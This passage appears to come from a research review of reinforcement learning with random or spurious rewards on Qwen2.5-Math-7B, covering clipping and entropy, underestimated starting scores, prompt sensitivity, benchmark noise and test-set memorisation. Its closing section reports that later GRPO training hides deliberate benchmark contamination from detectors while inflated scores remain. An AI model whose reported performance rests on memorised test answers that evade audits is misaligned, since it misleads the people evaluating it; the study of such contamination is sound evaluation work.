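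According to an earlier formula by Cui and colleagues, entropy falls when the reward favours answers that are already likely and rises when it favours unlikely ones. Random rewards favour neither, so the formula predicts no change. In Chen and colleagues' runs, however, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They explain that the earlier formula leaves out clipping and keeps only the largest term in the effect of an update. With random rewards, that term averages to zero, leaving a much smaller term proportional to the square of the step size.

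Without clipping, the direction of this smaller effect depends on how lopsided the model's choices already are. For two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that entropy falls on average when the more likely one has a probability below 0.824 and rises when the probability is higher. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 training questions 64 times each. On 358 of them, its answers were lopsided enough for entropy to rise, which fits what happened in the unclipped runs.

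This result is in tension with the claim that clipping is too small to matter, because a correction that touches one token in a thousand determined whether the model became more or less varied. It also suggests that the two teams agree more than their conclusions imply. Shao and colleagues hold that clipping concentrates the model on its likely behaviour, and a fall in entropy is that same concentration. The teams disagree about whether this concentration raises the score.

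Sharpening a model's distribution over answers should raise its accuracy on a question when its most likely answer is already right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time and five different wrong answers 10% each. A simple way to sharpen this distribution is to square the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 100%, which raises the right answer to 83% without adding any information. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% and two others 10% each, the same sharpening lowers the right answer to 25%. A test at temperature zero already takes the most likely token at every step, so sharpening would have to change which token is most likely to improve the score.

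Chen and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME papers. With clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell, but its score fluctuated without improving much over 20 passes through the data. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. They conclude that entropy has no direct causal effect on performance.

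Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, improved models by training them only to lower their entropy. Wang and colleagues also raised the score by training with no reward and only a term that encouraged higher entropy, meaning more varied outputs. If pushing entropy either way can raise the score, the change in entropy is unlikely to be the reason for the improvement. Gupta and Joshi therefore advise researchers not to rely on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

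Clipping is also used to keep training stable. Chen and colleagues regard it mainly as a limit on the size of each update. In one of their unclipped runs, on a distilled Llama model, the score rose by 11 points in 100 steps and then collapsed.

### Why strong models lose less

Chen and colleagues propose that whether a model improves on random rewards depends on how often it is already right, which could explain the gains if clipping and entropy do not. They also give a formula for the harm that random rewards do.

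Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. With correct rewards, each right answer earns 1 while the group's mean is n/G, so each is 1 − n/G above the mean. Added up over the right answers, the total push in their favour is n(1 − n/G), or n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues define the damage as this ideal push minus the push that the right answers actually receive from coin tosses, and they prove that the expected damage is

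n(G − n)/G

For 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are right, 3 when 12 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. From this they argue that random rewards harm strong models less, so strong models are more likely to improve.

| Right answers out of 16 | Ideal push | Average push from coin tosses | Expected damage | Typical variation in the damage (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
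| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

Coin-toss rewards give right answers no push on average, so the expected damage equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, at every value of n. A strong model loses less only because correct rewards would have pushed it less. The formula gives no way for random rewards to raise a score, however strong the model is.

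It also doesn't distinguish a strong model from a very weak one. A model that gets two answers right out of 16 has the same expected damage as one that gets 14 right, yet Chen and colleagues expect weak models to benefit least. They also prove that when most answers are right, more of the damage comes from right answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong answers that earn a reward. This is a reason to expect less reinforcement of bad working in strong models, but still not a reason to expect those models to improve.

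They also observe that training curves are noticeably smoother for models that start near 70% than for those that start near 50%. The formula predicts only about 8% less variation for the models that start near 70% (last column of the table), which seems too little to explain a visible difference.

The more promising part of Chen and colleagues' explanation is an informal argument about sharpening. On easy problems, a strong model already puts most of its probability on correct solutions, so concentrating that probability further can be enough to raise its score. Shao and colleagues propose something similar, but for useful habits rather than correct solutions. However, the argument requires something to concentrate the model's probability, and in Chen and colleagues' own unclipped runs, the model improved while its output became more varied.

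### The conflicting runs side by side

All of the runs below trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on coin-toss rewards.

| Team | Clipping | Training problems and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | On, limit 0.2 | DeepScaleR; several seeds, 200 steps | Consistent gains |
| Shao and colleagues | Deleted from the formula | Same | No gain on average, but some runs reach high scores |
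| Shao and colleagues | Inactive, with one update per batch | Same, with an eighth of the updates | Roughly flat |
| Chen and colleagues | On, limit 0.2 | DeepScaleR; several runs | Some runs get worse |
| Chen and colleagues | On, limit 0.15 or 0.1 | DeepScaleR; six runs per limit | Some runs fail, the rest reach about 70% |
| Chen and colleagues | Deleted from the formula | DeepScaleR; several runs | Often improves |
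| Oertell and colleagues | On | MATH; more than one seed | Up with one seed, down with another |

Oertell and colleagues' settings differ most from the others. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's group cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the model's maximum, and used a learning rate (the size of each parameter change) a fifth as large and batches half as large. Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, so the limit alone could affect which answers count as finished.

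The only acknowledged difference between Shao and colleagues' setup and Chen and colleagues' is the prompt, and the two papers contradict each other about it. Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of the training program verl, which asks for a boxed answer, and say that Shao and colleagues left that request out. But Shao and colleagues say they used Qwen's default prompt, and they quote it with the request included. This matters because the model's starting score is so sensitive to the prompt.

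Luck could explain much of the rest. If every run has a 50% chance of improving the model, with or without clipping, and a team trains six models each way, the two sets will differ by at least two successes 39% of the time. A team that saw five successes with clipping and three without could easily conclude that clipping helps, but another team would be just as likely to get the opposite result.

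Both teams found that some runs without clipping reach high scores, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain. Chen and colleagues' failed runs suggest that it isn't sufficient either, though it may still affect how likely a gain is.

### Random drift

Drift alone can substantially change a model's behaviour in ways that matter. Suppose that 65% of the 1,024 answers in a batch contain code, the share that Shao and colleagues measured on MATH-500 before training. By chance, the proportions of code and prose answers that earn a reward will typically differ by about three percentage points. The difference might favour code in one step and prose in the next. Because all questions share the same parameters, each chance difference makes the model slightly more or less likely to write code on every question.

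Such a drift could also nearly stop once almost every answer contains code, because few prose answers would be left to reward by chance. Shao and colleagues describe something similar. When they varied the probability of a reward, the score fluctuated for a while, then rose and stayed high. A model that starts with code in 65% of its answers is also closer to always writing code than to never writing it, which would make a helpful drift more likely for this model.

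Drift alone does not explain all the results. Shao and colleagues tried four non-zero reward probabilities, and all four eventually produced a gain, which would happen only once in 16 times if each run had an even chance. Oertell and colleagues' RLOO runs also had random updates, but their scores stayed flat. The bandit leans towards likely choices, which unbiased noise would not cause. The best explanation is a mixture of large random movement and a weaker bias towards what the model already does, but no experiment has measured the size of either.

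It is also uncertain what the bias strengthens. Shao and colleagues suggest code reasoning, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the gains to a circuit inside the model that retrieves memorised answers. An algorithm that makes likely behaviour more likely could strengthen either.

Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, still lists the mechanism as contested. Settling the role of clipping would require training with and without it, using the same prompt, the same number of updates and many more seeds. Reliably distinguishing a 50% chance of improvement from an 80% chance takes about 40 runs per setting.

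## Starting scores that were measured too low

Shao and colleagues measured every gain from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B against the model's score before training, which they reported as 49.4% on MATH-500. In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that this starting score and several like it were too low. They looked at seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers, including the random-reward paper, the one-example paper by Wang and colleagues, and three that reward a model for its own confidence. In most of them, the reported score for the untrained model was well below what its developers or independent evaluators had measured. In quite a few, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly.

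The objection relies on ordinary good practice in testing, such as a suitable answer format, a better program for reading the answers, the recommended temperature, the same length limit for every model and perhaps a few worked examples in the prompt. It doesn't require clever ways of drawing out hidden skill. If these ordinary changes raise the starting score, part of the apparent gain from training only corrects a bad measurement.

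The critics' preferred starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a study that Prabhu helped lead. It re-tested dozens of models with the same software, using no chat formatting for base models and the sampling settings that worked best for each model. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 64.3% on MATH-500 over three runs, 14.9 points higher than in the random-reward paper.

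### How much of each gain is left

This table compares the trained models' scores in the random-reward paper with both starting scores.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 afterwards | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | 49% |
| Majority-vote reward | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | 45% |
| One problem, correct reward | 75.4% | +26.0 | +11.1 | 43% |
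| Incorrect reward | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | 38% |
| Random reward | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | 30% |
| Format reward | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | none |

The higher starting score lowers every reward's gain by the same 14.9 points, so the smallest gains shrink most in proportion. The format reward's gain disappears. Random rewards now produce less than half the gain from correct rewards, down from almost three-quarters.

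The one-example result on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B holds up better. Wang and colleagues reported that training raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model at 51.7% before training, which reduces the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

### Whether the two scores can be compared

In an online discussion of the post, a reader who checked the figures found 49% believable, because Qwen's developers report only 55.4% on MATH for this model, with four worked examples in the prompt. The critics replied that the developers had used the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other reinforcement-learning papers had also measured about 64% on the subset. This doesn't fully answer the reader, because if the 500 problems are typical of the full test, chance should produce a gap of only two or three points, not nine. Test settings probably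 account for much of the gap.

The reader's second, more serious objection was that Chandak and colleagues took the starting score from one harness (the software that asks the questions and marks the answers) and the final score from another. A better harness might add 15 points to the untrained model's score alone, or to every model's score, which would leave the gains from training unchanged. The critics agreed that someone should run both models under the same harness, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Both sides settled on a milder conclusion, that the papers didn't contain enough evidence for their claims.

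Hochlehnert and colleagues' results make the second possibility unlikely, at least for correct rewards. Adding 14.9 points would raise the ground-truth model's score to 93.4%. The best model they tested that was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning scored 87.9%, and the developers' instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Three other models trained from the same base model, SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero, scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model in the same harness. The 14.2-point gain that remains in the table is within that range.

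No such cross-check exists for random rewards, so the 6.5-point figure could be too low or too high. Shao and colleagues later posted links to released models, which should make a direct test possible.

In their defence, Shao and colleagues got the 49.4% starting score with the default prompt that Qwen's developers supply, rather than picking an odd prompt to get a low start. They also report that their findings hold under several prompts, although the untrained model's score varies a lot between them.

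### Placeholder text as a prompt

The random-reward team gave the clearest demonstration of that sensitivity when they replaced the default prompt with "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text. One sentence of it served as the general instruction, and a short paragraph preceded the question. Nothing in it mentions mathematics, careful reasoning or the form of the answer. The MATH-500 score rose by 19.4 points to 68.8%, higher than with any existing prompt the team tested, including the one from *A Sober Look*.

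Training with random rewards for 300 steps took the same model to 70.8%. That differs from its score with a paragraph of mock Latin by ten problems out of 500, which is about what chance could produce.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tried the placeholder prompt on four Qwen models, averaging 15 runs per setting. They could not reproduce the full gain, but they saw a similar effect, and on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B the placeholder beat their own mathematics prompt. A prompt noticed because it scored well will usually score a little lower when someone else tries it, so the fair starting score is probably between 64% and 69%.

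The effect may occur because the default prompt is a poor fit for a base model. Base models have had little or no training on conversations, and Hochlehnert and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a prompt. The placeholder prompt, as they print it, ends with the question and lacks the marker that normally opens the model's turn, so the model may continue the text as it did in pretraining.

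Instruction tuning doesn't generally remove this sensitivity. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models depend heavily on the chat format they were trained with. Across the prompts and temperatures in the placeholder experiment, the MATH-500 score varied by roughly 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 12 for its instruction-tuned version and only three for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment did not include Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that s1 and LIMO started from.

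Mao and colleagues have evidence that the words around a question also affect what random-reward training can do. They trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 on "questions" made of random tokens. When they kept the usual instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, the model's score on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Since neither version contained any mathematics, the training can only have strengthened the model's response to the instruction. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from tidier formatting and how much from better working, and the best of 32 runs overstates the typical gain.

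### Getting the answer out of the response

The grading program for MATH-500 usually looks for the answer inside the "boxed" command, so a model whose mathematics is correct can still be marked wrong if it doesn't box its answer or reaches the length limit before finishing.

The problem can also affect training. In slides for a talk on their work, Shao and colleagues say that a few of the labels in their incorrect-reward experiment were variants of the right answer that the extraction program had failed to match, so training rewarded correct answers to those questions.

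Answer extraction can make a model seem to have gained more knowledge than it has. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on factual questions and counted the responses with no extractable answer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had 2,492 such responses, and a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning had 63. On the questions that both models answered, accuracy was 17.4% for the first and 17.1% for the second. The trained model would score higher on the whole test because it answers more often. Some of the missing answers were probably honest refusals. These are rarer in mathematics tests, so the effect there is likely to be smaller.

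In the one-example experiments, Wang and colleagues checked the untrained model's answers a second time with a language model and got almost the same score, so errors in extracting answers don't explain the low starting score. A better prompt would have to raise that score mostly by changing what the model writes, and only a little by making its answers easier for a program to read.

### What a gain that a prompt can match shows

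If a model with no further training scores 68.8% when given a paragraph of mock Latin, then it could already solve about 344 of the 500 problems. This supports part of the view that the skill was present but hidden.

If a prompt can match the gain from training, the model already had the ability, and the gain isn't evidence that training revealed anything new. The measured size of a latent capability depends on which prompt is treated as the model's default. Random rewards raised the score by 21 points when measured from Qwen's own prompt, but by only two when measured from the placeholder prompt. Someone assessing a model would do better to try a dozen prompts than to train it for a day on eight GPUs.

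Training with ground-truth rewards raised the model 9.7 points above its score with the placeholder prompt, and none of the prompts the team tried did as well. The gain may come partly from skill that other prompts would bring out and partly from learning from the answers.

### Luck on a test of 30 problems

Even with a good prompt and a good checker, a single score is partly luck. If a model solves a proportion p of all problems of a certain kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

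√( p(1 − p) / n )

A 50% score on the 30 problems of a year's AIME has a standard error of √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or about nine points, so scores from 32% to 68% are within two standard errors of it. On MATH-500, the standard error of a 50% score is 2.2 points.

The error has two sources. A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and the 30 problems are a sample of those the contest could have included. Running the test many times averages out the variation between attempts, but not the error from the choice of problems.

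Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the first kind by running nine models on AIME 2024 with 20 random seeds each. A model's score could vary by as much as 15 points from seed to seed. For one small reasoning model that solves about 29% of the problems, their figures imply a standard deviation of 6.3 points for a single run, 1.9 for the average of ten runs and 1.0 for the average of 30. On MATH-500, a single run of the same model varies by only about one point. The first version of their study, in April 2025, recommended at least ten runs for small tests, and the October revision recommends 30.

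Hardware also adds noise. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to eight points between computing clusters. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points.

If noise were the only source of error, published scores would be too low about as often as too high. Tu and colleagues re-tested seven trained models on AIME 2024, averaging 32 attempts per problem, and measured a lower score than the published one for six of them. The largest gap was for Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a published score of 46.7%. Tu and colleagues measured 30.9% and Hochlehnert and colleagues 29.7%, while its starting model scored 28.7%. Different test settings account for some of these gaps, but the pattern would also appear if lucky runs were more likely to be published.

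### s1 and LIMO measured again

On AIME 2024, s1 without budget forcing solved 15 problems, and its starting model solved eight. The difference is 23 points with a standard error of about 12 (treating the two scores as independent), just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. The s1 team also reported that budget forcing added two problems, or 6.7 points, and that s1 beat o1-preview by 12 points, but both of these smaller differences could easily be due to chance. LIMO's 41-point gain over the starting score its own team measured is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. On MATH-500, s1's gain of 8.6 points is about four standard errors.

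Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested LIMO, s1.1 (the version of s1 trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces) and their shared starting model in the same harness, which the critics could not do for the random-reward models. They ran each model ten times on each AIME and three times on each of the other tests. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
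|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 15.7% ± 4.7 | 13.0% ± 4.6 | 81.6% ± 0.5 | 40.3% ± 1.3 |
| LIMO | 57.8% ± 4.7 | 46.3% ± 5.5 | 94.6% ± 1.2 | 45.2% ± 2.3 |
| s1.1 | 61.3% ± 6.9 | 49.0% ± 6.9 | 94.8% ± 0.5 | 46.2% ± 0.8 |

The objection that starting scores were measured too low doesn't hold here. On AIME 2024, both models gain more than 40 points, and the re-measured starting score is lower than the s1 team's 26.7%. The re-measured score is close to the LIMO team's 16.5%, so the s1 team's single run probably scored high by luck. The gains on AIME 2025 are also above 30 points.

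A prompt that nobody tried might still raise the untrained model's score, but it would have to add more than 40 points on AIME 2024, about twice what the placeholder text added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues had already given the untrained model its own chat format, which usually suits instruction-tuned models best. The smaller version of s1.1 is further evidence against a measurement error. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's traces raised its MATH-500 score by 3.5 points and its AIME 2024 score from 12.3% to 19.0%, though the AIME gain is not statistically significant. If the traces mainly taught a model to present its answers in a form the checker can read, the smaller model should have gained much more.

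## Test problems the model had already seen

Even a fair starting score doesn't show whether a model works out its answers or has memorized them. The problems in MATH are public, and some GitHub repositories include them with their official solutions. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included such pages, random rewards may only have made it better at recalling the solutions.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues argued for this explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, first released in July 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They contrasted it with the rival explanation that Qwen models are good enough at mathematics to benefit even from noisy training.

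### Completing a half-shown problem

Their test for contamination doesn't require access to the training data. The researchers gave the model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's text and had it continue by choosing the most likely token at every step. A program then checked whether the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word and whether it contained the right answer.

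One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The researchers gave the models only the words before 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, completed the question exactly, listed the possibilities and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different, multiple-choice question about divisors and answered that instead.

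The table gives the results of this test with the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is updated with new problems, and this May 2025 version is newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Llama-3.1-8B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer from 60% of the text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer from the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
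| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

AIME problems have much the same style every year, so a model that was just good at guessing how such questions end should do about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 2024 questions and none from 2025. Together with the MATH-500 result, this is very strong evidence that the older questions were in its training data.

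The comparison with Llama is less informative about answers because, under these conditions, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 even when it saw the whole problem. Its 2.4% from partial problems is therefore weak evidence about memory. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer control. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and still got 15.0% right from the first 60% of the text, presumably because some openings already contain everything needed or because it guessed well. Some of Qwen's 53.6% will also come from such openings and guesses rather than memory.

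### Remembering the question and remembering the answer

A model can reproduce the rest of a test question and still answer it incorrectly. Given 80% of the text of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 questions word for word but answered only four correctly, so it got at least 13 of the 17 wrong. It also answered four correctly when given 40%, 60% or all of the text.

On MATH-500 the model probably remembered more than the questions. It completed 54.6% of them. If remembering a question did not affect its chance of solving it, the model would have solved about 72% of those, or 39% of the total, but it answered 53.6% correctly. It therefore seems to do unusually well on problems it can complete, perhaps because it had also read the solutions. Part of the difference may instead arise because the best-known problems are easier than average, or because a completion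 that differs from the original by one word counts as a failure.

The sample outputs are mixed evidence that the model had already seen the test problems. In one, the model completes a question about the number of divisors of a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab, where a and b are different primes greater than 2. It simplifies the expression to 2ab and correctly counts eight divisors. Its working doesn't suggest that it remembered the answer. In another, Qwen2.5-7B completes a question about how many grid points lie within 20 steps of the origin. It then writes a program that checks 1,681 points one by one and correctly gives the output as 841. The model never ran the program and wrote no formula for the total, so it probably recalled the number.

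The second example weakens the argument that code reasoning is a sign of real mathematics, at least when the program is too long to follow step by step. This objection does not apply to Shao and colleagues' test with altered numbers.

### Fresh arithmetic

To see what spurious rewards do when recall is impossible, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator of new arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made out of them. It then joins shorter expressions with randomly chosen operations until the result has between one and 20 steps, and it produces 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is

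45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A model will almost never match every digit of such an answer, so a reward of 1 or 0 would nearly always be 0. The researchers used a graded reward instead. If the model answers a and the true value is b, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8600 earns about 0.5.

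Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others of the same length, once with five-step and once with ten-step problems. Correct rewards raised the score steadily until it passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Two runs with random rewards were unstable and did not reliably improve the score. Rewarding wrong answers and withholding rewards from right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, and its score never passed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

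Wu and colleagues conclude that strong mathematical ability can't explain the MATH-500 gains, because the same ability should have let random rewards work on arithmetic too. But long arithmetic takes a different skill, because a contest problem mostly requires finding a method, while these arithmetic problems give the method and require ten exact calculations in a row. If random rewards work by strengthening useful habits, such as writing code or finishing an answer, they would help little with this arithmetic, since a model that turns the expression into Python still has to predict the digits of the output. The habit and memory explanations therefore both predict Wu and colleagues' result. Two random-reward runs per setting are also very few for a method whose results vary so much between runs.

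New contest problems are a better test. Most of the gains from spurious rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, which supports Wu and colleagues.

The researchers also compared the wording of the model's answers before and after training, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model was retrieving stored text. But correct rewards produced almost the same difference, with an overlap of 0.56 on MATH-500 and 0.19 to 0.23 on the arithmetic problems. The difference seems to come mainly from the type of problem, so it is weak evidence about what random rewards do.

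### Why the model started at 49.4%

Shao and colleagues measured a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, which is low for a model that remembers the answers to a large part of the test. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score to the chat template, the fixed set of markers a developer puts around a user's request. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it, so removing the markers raised the score about as much as the placeholder text or training on random rewards did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain comes largely from the model getting used to the template.

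The template also interferes with recall. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model produced the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% of the time with it. The low starting score is therefore compatible with the model having memorised a lot of material. It is equally compatible with hidden skill, because the template might interfere with calculation too.

Readers can check this in Wu and colleagues' appendix, which gives the model's average score over 16 attempts per problem, with and without the template, on old and new tests.

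| Test | With template | Without template | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8% | 68.5% | 1.4 |
| AMC | 35.3% | 49.5% | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5% | 18.3% | 1.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| Minerva | 8.9% | 11.4% | 1.3 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.8% | 9.5% | 1.7 |

Removing the template helped at least as much, in proportion, on the two tests that are newer than the model. The model can't have remembered those answers, so the template must also have been hiding some ability to work out answers. The exact ratio is uncertain because the counts are small. On AIME 2025, the model went from 17 right answers to 33 in 480 attempts.

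Ordinary training can also hide the effect of having seen test problems. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens of text. In one version of the text, they planted five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, within the first two billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped after they trained on the problems, then fell back to the level of the clean models as training continued.

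The contaminated model's advantage over the clean one returned after further training on clean data, whether by SFT or by GRPO with correct rewards, and was between two and four points in almost every case. Training without test problems can thus bring back answers that a model seemed to have forgotten, as the memory explanation requires. The effect is much smaller than the 21 points from random rewards, but the planted problems appeared only five times, while popular problems may appear on the web far more often.

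The models that Kocyigit and Yildirim trained with GRPO also did better on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that they had not planted. Their SFT models did better only on the planted problems. Models can evidently learn skills from leaked problems that carry over to others, so a gain that begins with contamination isn't always pure recall.

### Signs of recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, released in January 2026 and presented at ICML that year, Lecheng Yan and colleagues looked for the model's memory of test problems. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on spurious rewards. Their analysis depends on treating a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They compared these questions with ones the model got right both times.

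They first measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about a piece of text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token) )

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means that it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. For Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

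Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model loses general language ability as it gains a shortcut from question to stored answer. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Reinforcement learning trains only the model's replies, so the model can easily become worse at predicting the wording of questions. Any model that improves on a test, by whatever means, should also become more confident of the right answers.

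To find where in the network the change takes place, they copied the trained model's internal activity, one layer at a time, into the untrained model and measured how much of the improvement came with it. The improvement carried over well up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. Earlier layers also carried the improvement over well, so the experiment shows where the effect ends better than where it begins. Neither Llama nor Qwen3-8B showed this pattern, although Qwen3-8B had also completed partial problems.

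They then put the original parameters back into layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Its accuracy on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while its accuracy on the comparison questions barely changed. However, the untrained model already scored 78% on the supposedly leaked questions, even though the set was made up of questions it got wrong. It must be able to answer most of them correctly on another attempt or under slightly different conditions. An unreliable memory of the answers and an unreliable ability to solve the problems would explain this equally well.

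In another experiment, Yan and colleagues multiplied the activity of ten neurons in a layer by a constant. Weakening such neurons in layer 18 lowered the score on the tests they consider contaminated by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench. These changes in score are small, and the appendix's results for every layer and strength range from 32.5% to 57.5% with little pattern. The researchers also chose the neurons partly because their output favours the tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could raise a score whether the model remembers answers or works them out.

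One example does look like recall. When the researchers strengthened the neurons, the model tried to evaluate an infinite sum of Fibonacci fractions whose true value is 2. It wrote out partial sums that rose past 2 to 2.519, then concluded that they converge to 2. This contradicts its working, so the answer must have come from either memory or the strengthened neurons.

Other questions on the leaked list look different. One asks for a + b, where a < x < b is the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. In a successful attempt, the model divides by 2, adds 1 and gets −1 < x < 5, so the sum is 4. In a failed attempt, it forgets to add 1 on the right-hand side and answers 3. Yan and colleagues describe the second attempt as a failed retrieval, though most readers would call it an algebra mistake.

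The sorting rule assumes what the study sets out to prove. If every question that turned from wrong to right counts as leaked, the whole gain on MATH-500 is recall by definition, and the results can't show a gain from better use of real skill. The two groups of questions also differ in difficulty, which alone could produce different activity inside the network. To show that the circuit stores memories, the researchers would need to sort the questions by an independent sign of leakage, such as whether the untrained model can complete them from the first 60%.

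Independent evidence of contamination doesn't always match Yan and colleagues' classification. They treat Minerva as contaminated, and resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on it by 16 points, more than on MATH-500. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 Minerva questions when given 60% of the text. If the model had not seen Minerva, these layers do something other than recall test problems.

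Scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly after training on spurious rewards, and the gains were on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute these gains to better formatting and latent capabilities. They accept that spurious rewards can elicit some skill, so the dispute is about how much of the MATH-500 gain has the same causes.

Their last experiment gives a rough idea of how many improved answers depend on the circuit. They built a detector that weakens the suspect neurons only when a question looks leaked. Of 128 questions that had turned from wrong to right, the detector acted on 79, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector never acted on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. At least 15% of the improved answers therefore seem to depend on the circuit. The other 85% stayed right, though some of those may rely on memories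 stored elsewhere.

### Detecting contamination after later training

An outside auditor usually sees only a finished model, and later training can remove the signs that most detectors look for. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on clean reasoning examples together with half the problems from six tests and a stronger model's solutions to them. They then tried to tell the leaked half from the other half.

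Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen leaked problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. A simple detector that looks for unusual confidence scored 75% right after the contamination and 61% after a short run of GRPO on clean problems. The model's inflated test scores largely remained after GRPO, averaging 45.6% across the six tests, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data.

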